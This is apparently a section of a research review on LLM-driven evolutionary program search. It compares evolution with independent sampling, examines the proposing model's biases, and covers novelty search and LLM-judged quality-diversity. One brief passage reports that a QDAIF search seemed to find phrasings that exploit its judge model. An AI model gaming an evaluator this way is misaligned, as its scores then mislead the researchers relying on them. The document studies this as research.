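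The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent sampling. Each range covers the ratios for OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. Oved and colleagues ran the main comparison with GPT-5 mini and repeated parts of it with two other models.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested |
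| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution beat repeated sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. On the three Heilbronn combinations, evolution won by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues attribute the larger lead on Heilbronn to the many successive improvements the problem allows, so that editing a good program can keep improving it.

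Comparing at equal tokens instead of equal proposals made less difference than their argument would lead one to expect. At equal proposals, evolution was already within 5% of repeated sampling on 11 of the 15 combinations, and the switch lowered its average advantage only from 9% to 7%. Six times as many samples helped little because the results of sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of samples added nothing on circle packing, less than half a percent on PRISM and transaction scheduling, 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem and 3.6% on Cloudcast.

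Evolution, by contrast, was still improving when the comparison stopped. The comparison ended where the independent samples ran out, and they covered only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. Oved and colleagues therefore describe their margins as lower bounds. Counting tokens may also slightly overstate evolution's cost, since many of its extra tokens are prompt text, which providers usually charge less for than text the model writes.

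A percentage can also hide how much an improvement matters. The best known circle packing before AlphaEvolve had a sum of radii of 2.634, and AlphaEvolve's record of 2.6359 is 0.07% higher. If evolution reaches 2.636 and that is 1.04 times the result of independent sampling, then independent sampling reaches only about 2.53, well below the earlier record. A 4% gain could therefore decide whether a search breaks a record, though it might not justify a more complicated search for someone scheduling requests to a server.

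The choice of model changed the result more than the choice of unit did. On the three systems tasks, evolution's average advantage at equal tokens was about 2% with GPT-5 mini and 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Cloudcast, the advantage was roughly zero with GPT-5 mini and more than 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The evaluator was the same for both models, so how much it steers the search also depends on the model.

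### Cases where feedback clearly helps

In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) searched for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. In their main simulation, the network could not provide the guaranteed speeds of all four services at once, so the program had to choose which guarantees to meet as signals faded and recovered. Each method had ten runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 64 proposals per run. In the evolutionary runs, 16 proposals were first drafts and 48 each revised one of the four best programs so far.

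Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari tested the winning programs on new data, using a scale on which a simple fixed-threshold rule scores 0% and a policy that knows the true state of every signal scores 100%. Independent sampling averaged 16.3% and evolution 32.1%. Results varied a lot between runs, and the gap is only about twice its standard error. Evolution also used longer prompts, so independent sampling would have had more attempts at equal cost, but it improved little after its first few draws, so extra attempts might not have closed the gap.

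When evolution started from the fixed-threshold rule, the average rose to 51.0%, although that rule scores 0% on the scale. The rule contains a formula for how signal quality affects speed, which the task description left out. Much of the improvement may therefore come from information that a person supplied. A rule written by an expert scored 58.9%, and evolution starting from it reached 64.9%.

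In a smaller version of the task, when a service's signal is too weak to meet its guarantee, the best response is to give its capacity to other services. With one version of the prompt, 13 of 20 first drafts included such a rule. But no version of the prompt led the model to put the signal threshold in the right place, and none of 144 programs written without feedback beat the best fixed division of capacity. Evolution, guided by the evaluator's scores, found a threshold that worked and produced a program that beat the fixed division.

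*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests feedback in a simpler form. Its method keeps only the best program found so far and asks the model for 64 or 512 separate edits to it. If the best edit scores at least as high, it replaces the current program. The comparison method, repeated sampling, always edits the original program. Both put one program in the prompt, so an equal number of model calls should use roughly the same amount of compute.

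Beck and colleagues used a different open model for each of three mathematical problems, with three runs per method:

- On circle packing, keeping the best program was clearly better. The best run reached 2.635983, slightly above AlphaEvolve's result, after 14 rounds of 512 edits and less than five hours on eight processors. It reached the same score without the expert prompt and starting code.
- On Erdős' minimum overlap problem, it produced the best single result, though repeated sampling also did well on average. Removing the starting code made the results much worse.
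- On sums and differences of sets, the two methods did equally well, and each had a run that reached the same best score of 1.1095.

The last problem asks for a set of whole numbers whose pairs have many distinct differences but few distinct sums. Beck and colleagues noticed that the starting code looked only at numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and contain numbers in the millions. A longer run that used a different model, included a hint about this and had no starting code came within 1% of AlphaEvolve's result. Choosing the best edit cannot help much if the starting code keeps leading the model to the wrong kind of set.

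*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports a similar advantage for feedback with Qwen3-Coder-30B, another fairly small model. Its full system did better on average than repeated edits to the initial program on every AlphaEvolve benchmark problem it tested. For packing 32 circles, the full system was the only version that beat AlphaEvolve.

### How much of the search is needed

The success of *Hill Sampling* suggests that a search can use feedback without islands, an elaborate archive or several parents per prompt. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. Their baseline also always edits the best program so far. They added the features of OpenEvolve and of TTT-Discover's search component one at a time, which produced 30 search procedures. They compared these on three mathematical problems with four models of 3 to 120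 billion parameters, using more than 3.1 million model calls.

Gupta and colleagues compared the best of five runs of each procedure with the best of five baseline runs that used the same number of calls. They estimated how often each procedure would win on at least 7 of the 12 combinations of model and problem. The most successful procedure, which edited a randomly chosen earlier program 20% of the time and the best one otherwise, did so in an estimated 91% of comparisons. However, one of 30 procedures is likely to do well by chance, and the result was no longer significant after a correction for this. The complete OpenEvolve design came last, at 3%.

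These results suggest that most of the benefit comes from the simplest use of the evaluator, deciding which program to edit next. They do not cast doubt on feedback itself, because the baseline also chooses its parent by score and the study does not test independent sampling. Some features still helped on particular problems. Occasionally returning to older programs improved the results of both larger models on the Heilbronn problem, where Oved and colleagues also found the clearest benefit from evolution.

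Since no procedure was best in every case, Gupta and colleagues tried choosing one during the search. The best score halfway through a run usually predicted the final score well. They started 12 runs with different procedures, used the evaluator's scores to stop the weaker ones at three checkpoints, and finished only one. This raised the average score from 84.4% to 85.8% with the same number of calls as five baseline runs.

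Scores can influence the model by determining which programs go into the prompt or by appearing in the prompt as numbers. In *DeltaEvolve*, Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026) separated these two effects by running an AlphaEvolve-style search on five tasks in three versions: the usual one, one that hid the numbers, and one that showed the numbers but picked earlier programs at random.

| Task | Usual search | Numbers hidden | Random programs |
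|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimization | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 |
| Hexagon packing | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 |
| Finding a formula from data | 3.265 | 3.179 | 2.576 |
| Solving a differential equation | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.803 |
| Fast convolution | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 |

Hiding the numbers changed the results by less than 3%, while choosing programs at random lowered them by 9% to 46%. In these runs, the evaluator influenced the search almost entirely by selecting examples.

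That seems to conflict with the success of conditioned sampling, which also picks earlier programs at random. The results may differ because conditioned sampling draws only from the latest round and restarts regularly, while Jiang and colleagues drew from the whole history, including its weakest programs. The experiments also used different models and tasks, and neither group tested which of these differences mattered.

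Feedback can also include much more than a score. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets the proposer run its own experiments on a program before submitting the next version. On two heuristic-design tasks, this system beat both OpenEvolve and an otherwise identical system without experiments. It reached their final quality with far fewer evaluations and at a comparable cost. The choice between evolution and sampling therefore also depends on what information the model can get from each attempt.

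### Why the results differ

A variant of the earlier ten-step example, with costs added, shows how these results can fit together. If a good program needs $k$ improvements and a proposal has probability $q$ of supplying any one of them, independent sampling takes $1/q^k$ samples on average, while a search that finds the improvements one after another takes about $k/q$ proposals. If a proposal costs $c$ times as much as an independent sample, evolution is cheaper when

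$$c\,k\,q^{\,k-1}<1.$$

The table uses $c = 6$, the average ratio that Oved and colleagues measured, and gives the cost of a success as a multiple of the cost of one independent sample.

| Chance of each improvement | Improvements needed | Independent sampling | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 32 | 60 |
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 100 | 120 |
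| 1 in 10 | 5 | 100,000 | 300 |

A stronger model has a higher $q$, which favours sampling. On a problem that needs five improvements, sampling takes less compute than evolution for the stronger model in the table, but more than 300 times as much for the weaker one. This is consistent with evolution helping FunSearch a lot, since its model was weak by current standards and had little information about the problem. It is also consistent with independent sampling performing well with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evolution may still be useful with stronger models, because people can also use them on harder problems that need more improvements.

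A longer path favours evolution even when the model is strong, as the row with ten improvements shows. The Heilbronn problem seems to need a long path, because feedback helped there in several studies with different models. The number of improvements needed also depends on where the search starts. An expert prompt or a good seed program can supply some of them and make sampling look better.

The budget determines whether a comparison can detect a difference. If both methods have 1,000 units for the problem in the second row, both will almost certainly succeed and their final scores will tie. If they have only ten, both will usually fail. An experiment that reports only the best score at one budget may therefore show no difference between methods that need very different budgets to solve the same problem.

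The unit used to measure the budget matters most when the path is short. If a proposal and a sample use the same amount of the budget ($c=1$), evolution wins or ties in every row of the table. With $c=6$, it loses in three of the five rows.

Evolution will do worse than the formula predicts when the evaluator misses an improvement or an improvement leads to a dead end. On the problem of sums and differences of sets, for example, ShinkaEvolve stopped at 1.1095, while independent sampling reached 1.1237.

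### What this means for a new goal

In nearly all of these experiments, the prompt stated the goal. They therefore measure how much the evaluator adds to a description of the task. The evaluator would have to contribute more if the prompt did not mention the goal. FunSearch's test without evolution comes closest to that situation, and the model did badly there without feedback.

When independent sampling matches evolution, the task description and the model's prior provide most of the search's direction. Changing only the evaluator would then select a different winner from the same collection of programs. Scoring an existing collection with the new evaluator shows whether it already contains a good program for the new goal, and requires no further model calls. If it does, changing the evaluator is enough. If not, the next thing to try is a new set of samples with a description of the new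 goal.

When evolution far outperforms repeated sampling, the evaluator has guided the model to programs it would rarely or never write unaided, as with the signal threshold in the mobile network. A new evaluator then has a real chance of guiding the model to different programs. But the new goal must also be reachable through a series of improvements that the evaluator can detect and the model can make, which success on the old goal does not guarantee.

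## Preferences the language model brings to the search

Even a flawless evaluator can leave much of the result to the language model's proposal distribution, which then acts like an unstated second objective. When several kinds of program score equally well, the archive fills with whichever kind the model writes most readily, and the winner usually comes from that kind. When scores differ only slightly, a strong preference in the model can outweigh the difference.

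For a simple archive, it is possible to calculate how much a habit counts. Suppose the model writes programs of kind $x$ with probability $p(x)$, they all score $s(x)$, and the archive picks each stored program as a parent with weight $e^{s/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature like FunSearch's. The share of parents that are of kind $x$ is then proportional to

$$p(x)\,e^{s(x)/T}=\exp\!\left(\frac{s(x)+T\ln p(x)}{T}\right).$$

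When parents are sampled with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/T}$, the model's tendency to write some programs more often than others has the same effect as adding $T\ln p(x)$ to the score, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model writes program $x$. If one kind of program is 99 times as common as another, the rarer kind has to score about $4.6\,T$ higher to supply as many parents. FunSearch weakens this effect by grouping programs with identical scores and giving each group a weight that doesn't depend on its size. Within a group, the more common kind still supplies more parents.

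### A common family and a rare one

Suppose a task has two families of solutions. The model writes one with probability 0.99 and the other, which is slightly better, with probability 0.01. The search draws independent proposals and keeps the best. The table gives the chance that the best proposal comes from the rarer family in two cases. In the first, every program in the rarer family beats every program in the common one. In the second, scores in each family follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the rarer family's average is one standard deviation higher.

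| Proposals | Rarer family always scores higher | Scores overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 15% |

In the first case, a large enough budget overcomes the model's habit, unless it never writes such programs. In the second, the common family has 99 times as many chances to produce an unusually high score, which usually outweighs its lower average even after 1,000 proposals.

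Feedback can strengthen the model's preference for the common family of programs. After ten proposals, there is a 90% chance that the archive holds only programs from that family. If editing one of them produces a member of the rarer family once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of finding one in the next 990 proposals is 63%. Without feedback, those 990 proposals would almost certainly include one.

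### Symmetry in FunSearch's results

The clearest natural example is the symmetry of the three full-size admissible sets that FunSearch found in 12 dimensions. The coordinates fall into four groups of three, and a symmetric set stays the same when the three entries in any group rotate. All three sets had this property, although fewer than 1% of full-size sets do. Three full-size sets drawn at random would all have it less than one time in a million.

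Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain the rarity by noting that exchanging 1s and 2s can turn one valid set into another. The simplest exchange swaps every 1 and 2 in a single coordinate, which keeps the set valid because the rules treat the two numbers alike. There are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to choose which coordinates to swap, and only 2⁴ = 16 treat the three coordinates in each group the same way. A symmetric set is therefore one of 4,096 related sets, of which about 0.4% share its symmetry.

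The score counted only the size of the set, so it did not reward symmetry. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say the symmetry arose because symmetric solutions take less information to specify and because a model trained on human code tends to write similar code. The winning function looks like ordinary code. It loops through the coordinates and applies the same rules to each, using a coordinate's position only through its remainder after division by four. A function with a separate rule for each coordinate would be longer, and programmers seldom write such functions.

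Python's handling of negative list positions also helped. The function looks up the entry four places back, and Python counts negative positions from the end of the list, so position 0 is linked to position 8. The same line would fail in a language that treats a negative position as an error.

The language model may be only partly responsible for FunSearch's short, symmetric programs, because the archive also favours shorter programs among those with equal scores. Symmetric priority functions may also produce full-size sets more easily, in which case the score indirectly rewarded symmetry. Romera-Paredes and colleagues contrast FunSearch with genetic programming, which they say lacks the bias towards human-like code. But they tested random mutations only with a skeleton that already contained the symmetry, so nobody knows whether random mutations would have found symmetric sets without that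 skeleton.

The bias helped because it suited the problem, since a program of a few lines generates the set of 237,984 vectors behind FunSearch's best bound. Romera-Paredes and colleagues loosely describe this as a search for objects with low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Such a search covers far fewer candidates, and it does well when they include a good solution.

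Users can also strengthen the bias deliberately. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted programs that work for every problem size, they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small sizes. They report that less data seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas.

### When the same habits hurt

A language model's habit of writing short, regular code is a handicap if the best solution is irregular. Search mode avoids much of this problem, because a short search program can find an irregular object. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve also does well on problems whose best solutions are irregular.

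A preference for familiar ideas is harder to avoid. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve excels when a problem needs the right combination of standard ideas, and is probably the wrong tool when it needs a deep new one. In one of their problems, the goal was to find small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction matched a published one outside a three-dimensional part of the space, up to trivial changes of variable. The team had not supplied the paper. Gemini may have learned the construction in training, or the construction may be the natural one to find.

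Models also favor certain tools. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) examined eight models and noted that defaulting to well-known libraries can speed up prototyping. In a long search, the same default could keep programs that use a more suitable library out of the archive.

### What a search spends its proposals on

Pelleriti and colleagues studied what models change during a search. Their dataset, EvoTrace, covers 121 runs of 100 iterations each on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. The runs used five models and four search systems: OpenEvolve, EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, which uses written lessons from earlier attempts to guide its edits.

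A language model sorted the 10,479 edits into nine types, often giving one edit several labels. The types are tuning numbers, refining a routine, replacing a core algorithm, adding a component, making code more efficient, fixing a bug, removing code, reorganizing code, and adding or removing an external library.

Tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that involved a library, 1.61 times for efficiency edits and 1.55 times for new algorithms. Only 104 edits, about 1% of the total, involved a library. The 3.58 figure is also the least reliable, because library edits were the only type whose labels failed a check against a human annotator.

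Tuning was still useful. It was 1.32 times as common among the edits that set a new best score as among all edits.

The amount of tuning also depends on how the system asks for changes. On one contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues measured the share of changed lines that differed from an earlier, deleted line only in their numbers. It was 20% when DeepSeek's reasoning model submitted a list of edits and 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program. A model's apparent preference for tuning may therefore come largely from the prompt format.

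About 30% of the lines the models added restored something they had deleted earlier in the same line of descent, typically five iterations before. In one run, a cooling rate changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back, then later disappeared and returned. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to their appendix, the 30% figure also includes lines whose numbers, comments or spacing differ. The share of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some increase is expected because deleted lines accumulate. Restoring a line can also be the right way to undo a bad edit.

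Pelleriti and colleagues also replayed 36 of the prompts that had produced a new best program. The resulting programs almost always ran but almost never reproduced the original, and they recovered a median of 76% of its score. They conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible from the same prompt. That conclusion is too strong, because the 76% is a share of the whole score, not of the improvement. If the parent already scored 95% as much as the new program, a replay that reached 76% would be worse than the parent.

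A classical method could have done much of the tuning. The team took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model pick out up to eight adjustable numbers in each. They then tuned these numbers using Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to choose the next values to try, with a limit of 24 evaluations per program. Tuning improved 22 of the programs. The team compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program each run later found, and 13 matched or beat it. On one Heilbronn problem, the run finished at 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886. A user could therefore stop such a search early and use an optimizer to set the numbers.

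On the contest problems, a better score did not always mean a better program. The searches used public test cases. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 of the results on the private cases that decide the contest, nine had improved, nine had got worse and 12 had stayed the same. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public cases. The choice of test cases probably caused this, not the models' habits, but someone who looks only at the public score cannot tell which did.

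### Editing with no score at all

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection to isolate the model's habits, accepting every valid program. They gave a model a short program that controls an agent on a grid and asked it to modify the program, then to modify the result, and so on for 300 steps. They counted the different programs and the different outlines that appeared, where an outline keeps the loops and branches but ignores details such as which way the agent turns.

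The table compares Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite under four instructions with a classical method that replaces a random part of the program. The figures are averages per chain of 300 steps.

| Method or instruction | Different programs | Different outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 270 | 143 |
| "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
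| "a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

Gurkan and colleagues tried 50 wordings, each with three starting programs, and 87% of the chains produced fewer than 20 outlines. In one chain, the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two programs.

Some of this narrowness comes from the model following instructions, since a request for a small mutation rules out most new outlines. The model also received only the latest program, so it had no way to avoid repeating earlier ones. But differently worded instructions that seemed to mean the same thing could give very different results.

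The choice of model also mattered. One chain with Claude Sonnet 4 produced only six programs, all with the same outline, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 outlines. The seven models ranked much the same under all four instructions, but there was only one chain for each combination of model and instruction. The experiment used a tiny artificial language, and models may vary their code more in a language they know well. The counts also do not show whether chains that start from different programs converge on the same programs, which would be stronger evidence of a shared preference.

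A search can do well with narrow proposals. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on eight tasks. The strongest models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the possible solutions. Measures of the solutions' novelty did not predict the final result. Models with similar ability at the start often searched very differently, so a user cannot infer how a model will search from its first attempts.

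### Different models, similar programs

Swapping one company's model for another's will not reveal any habits the two share. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had 24 models write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming problems and compared them with people's submissions. They measured variety with the Vendi score, an effective number of different solutions. It equals 1 if all the solutions are the same and *n* if all *n* are completely different.

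Human solutions scored 14.27 for diversity, and the most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, even though the models had almost twice as many solutions per problem. With the best strategy for producing varied code, a model reached about 70% of human diversity. Pooling ordinary solutions from all 24 models produced less variety than prompting a single model appropriately, because the models tended to use the same popular approach. The similarity measure used for these scores agrees only moderately with the judgements of stronger models, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

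Research on ordinary text supports the same conclusion, though less clearly than first reported. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers, but the rest included many different images, and the weaver was only the fourth most common.

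Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline. The original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look different. Answers to the same prompt can seem similar even when they express different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this, the original answers were still very similar two to three times as often as answers with different ideas. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, as it did in the experiments with code.

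### Three tests for a habit

A user who suspects that the model has shaped the result can first choose a measurable feature, such as program length, symmetry or use of a particular library. Three changes to the search then help show where the feature comes from.

The test of a language model's preferences that needs the least computation is to give every valid program the same score and see where the population drifts. Gurkan and colleagues recommend a similar trial for choosing a prompt. In a full search system, the archive can cause drift too. FunSearch would put all the programs in one group and favour the shorter ones. Its four-hourly resets would refill half the islands with the seed program, which would remain every island's best because no later program could score higher. A user would need to switch off the resets and the preference for shorter programs, or repeat the test with random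 mutations in place of the language model to measure how much drift the archive causes.

A second test reverses the sign of the score. If $F_+$ is the average value of the feature in winning programs under the normal score and $F_-$ is the average under the reversed one, then

$$\frac{F_+-F_-}{2}$$

estimates the evaluator's effect, and the midpoint $(F_++F_-)/2$ estimates where the feature would settle without it. Suppose the seed has 20 lines and the winners average 60 lines under the normal score and 50 under the reversed one. The evaluator then accounts for about five lines in either direction, and programs grow to about 55 lines whichever goal they serve.

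The programs could be growing because the language model tends to lengthen code, or because both goals need long programs. The constant-score test gives every program the same score. If programs still grow to about 55 lines, the model's tendency is the likely cause. If they stay near 20 lines, the two goals probably need the extra code.

When the score is reversed, the evaluator must still reject broken programs, or the search will produce them. As in the strict retargeting test, the instructions must not describe the old goal. The cap set search suits this test because its skeleton allows only valid sets, whether the score rewards large or small ones.

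The third test keeps the evaluator and changes the proposer. If a feature appears with one model and disappears with another, the evaluator alone cannot be the cause. Each model needs several runs, because the difference could be due to chance. With three runs per model, if three of the six runs have the feature, all three will come from a given model by chance one time in 20. If both models produce the feature, the cause may be the evaluator or a preference the models share, so the comparison should include random mutations or another proposer that is not a language model. The result is harder to interpret when the evaluator uses a language model as a judge, because the judge may share the proposer's preferences.

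### A bias is not necessarily a goal

These studies show that models write some programs far more often than others, but they do not establish that a model also pursues an objective of its own. The term $T\ln p(x)$ is not evidence of such an objective, because the same formula can describe any uneven distribution, such as the rolls of a loaded die, as if something were being maximized.

Stronger evidence that the model has an objective would be that it compensates for obstacles. Suppose the evaluator starts to penalize symmetric programs. If the symmetry is only a habit, such programs should become less common as the archive fills with others. If the model keeps writing new kinds of symmetric programs that escape the penalty, even though easier high-scoring programs are available, an objective becomes a more plausible explanation.

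None of these experiments tested for such behaviour, and several of the observed habits changed easily. One line of the prompt raised the average number of outlines from 1.7 to 140, and a different edit format cut tuning from 20% to 2%. A stable goal should be less sensitive to wording. The consistent ranking of models across instructions suggests that some tendencies belong to the model, but these could still be habits rather than goals.

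## Aiming the search at novelty instead of a fixed goal

Some researchers give a search no goal except to find something new or interesting. The score then depends on what the search has already found, so the same program can score well early in a run and badly later. This conflicts with Google Cloud's advice that a program should always get the same score.

### Novelty search

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) proposed rewarding novelty because a score that measures progress can lead a search into a dead end. For example, someone whose index fingers are stuck in a woven finger trap has to push them together to get free, but a score that rewarded pulling them apart would never lead to that move.

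The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours so far:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$th nearest behaviour in the current population or in an archive of earlier behaviours that were novel when they appeared. Suppose $k=2$ and earlier robots in a corridor stopped after 1, 2, 3 and 9 metres. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres scores 0.5, and one that stops at 6 metres scores 3. The position of the exit makes no difference.

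Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. They evolved the small neural networks that steer the robots, choosing parents by closeness to the goal, by novelty or at random.

| How the search chose parents | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
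| At random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

On the easier maze, novelty search took about 18,000 evaluations on average, while the goal-based search took about 56,000. On the harder maze, choosing parents by their progress toward the goal worked no better than choosing them at random.

The results of novelty search depend heavily on how it measures the distance between behaviours. Lehman and Stanley compared only the places where robots stopped, so thousands of different networks whose robots ended in the same corner counted as one behaviour. They chose that measure because the task was to reach a place. If they had counted turns instead, a robot could have earned a high score by spinning on the spot a new number of times. The score doesn't include the goal, but the person who chooses the distance measure has to know which differences matter for the task, so applying novelty search to a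 different task means choosing a new measure.

### Quality-diversity as the goal

Novelty search selects for new behaviours regardless of their quality. Quality-diversity search looks for a varied collection of good solutions, usually with MAP-Elites, the grid archive from the walking-robot experiment. The usual measure of success is the QD score, the sum of the best quality scores from each cell.

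Suppose a search for short stories uses a grid of two genres by two endings and scores quality from 0 to 1. Three new stories arrive one after another.

| New story | Romance, happy | Romance, tragic | Horror, happy | Horror, tragic | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.9 | 0.6 | empty | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| happy romance, 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.6 | empty | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| happy horror, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
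| tragic romance, 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

The grid rejects only the best of the three. If the axes had been length and point of view, that one might have filled an empty cell. Changing the axes can redirect the search even if the quality score stays the same.

A simulator can measure a robot's height and mass, but researchers began to use language models to judge qualities that no simple program can assess, such as the genre of a story or whether a task is worth learning.

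### Judging which tasks are interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to choose which tasks a learning agent practises. The agent is a neural network rather than a program, but the evaluation problem is the same. An existing method favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. This skips tasks that are too easy or too hard, but the agent can go on learning trivial variations indefinitely. OMNI gives the model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and asks which others are interesting. It then cuts the sampling weight of any task the model labels boring to a thousandth.

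The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The test had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as collecting a larger number of the same item, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. With GPT-3 as the judge, the agent typically learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks. It learned nine when the choice of task depended only on changes in success rates, and three when every task was equally likely to be chosen. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the corresponding figures were eight, four and one, with GPT-4 as the judge.

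The language models did almost as well as an ideal judge that the researchers built, so they could recognize what the researchers meant by "boring", including when the boring tasks were rewordings or combinations of other tasks. But the researchers had defined "boring" themselves, so the test does not show whether the models share people's judgement in less obvious cases.

In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 proposed the tasks as well. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with two when new tasks were generated at random and chosen based on changes in success rates. But a random task could require up to ten kitchen states in sequence, while GPT-4 suggested simpler tasks, such as picking up a knife. Much of the gain probably came from proposing tasks that the agent could learn, whether or not they were interesting.

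*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to tasks written as code. A language model reads some related tasks from an archive, including failed ones, and describes a new task for a simulated robot. It then writes Python code that builds the scene, rewards the robot and checks for success. Before training starts, a model judge compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. This resembles novelty search, with the judge replacing the distance formula.

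In one run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at six. The judge rejected only one of the 23 tasks, so it had little direct influence on the search. The proposer may already have been writing interesting tasks, or the proposer and the judge may have had the same preferences.

Faldor and colleagues also tested one version of the system without its archive and another with neither the judge nor the request for interesting tasks. Both produced less varied tasks than the full system. The researchers measured variety with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They ran each version three times, and the full system's three runs would all beat another version's three by chance one time in 20 even if the two were equally good. The robot also mastered more new tasks with the full system, but a task counted only if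 a language model judged it interesting. The count therefore partly measures how well the system's tasks meet the standards of the kind of judge it already uses.

In a study of OMNI-EPIC, 50 people judged whether the robot had completed its tasks, and their judgments agreed with the automatic success check 72.7% of the time. The study did not test whether the tasks were interesting.

### Judging stories and poems

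*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) provides the most informative comparison with human judgement. Its method, QDAIF, runs MAP-Elites on texts. The proposer takes a few earlier texts as input and generates another like them. A judge model then answers a yes-or-no question about whether the result is good or on topic, and the probabilities of the two answers give the quality score. Another question places the text on an axis, such as romance to horror. A user can change the target by rewording the questions.

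The researchers generated opinions about eating vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician, with five runs of 2,000 iterations per method. QDAIF clearly beat every simpler method by the judge's own scores. People then rated a sample of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. The human QD score in the table combines their quality ratings with the number of categories they found in each set.

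| Method | Examples in the prompt | Human QD score | Human quality rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | texts from the grid | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Fixed examples | hand-written texts | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Shuffled examples | the same texts in varying order | 0.696 | 3.50 |
| Quality only | the 100 texts the judge scored highest | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| Random search | any earlier texts | 0.606 | 3.30 |

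QDAIF's lead over fixed examples almost disappears when people rate the texts. The fixed-examples method involves no search; it samples texts independently and uses the judge only to pick among them afterwards. Searching only for a higher quality score from the judge produced texts that people liked less than those from fixed examples. Each method's figures rest on only 15 texts, with two raters per text, and the raters were the authors and their colleagues. The small differences therefore mean little, but the human ratings don't show the large advantage that QDAIF had in the judge's scores.

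The judge's quality scores generally rose with the human ratings, and it agreed with a rater about a text's category 73% of the time, as often as the raters agreed with each other. But among texts that the judge scored above 0.995 out of 1, its scores no longer tracked the human ratings. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings that exploit the judge. Errors in this range are especially harmful because the archive keeps the highest-scoring texts.

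An embedding model was an even weaker judge. It scored texts by their similarity to a short description of the topic, so the search produced texts that nearly repeated the description. In one pair of otherwise matching runs, people rated these texts 1.7 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for texts from the run that used the language-model judge.

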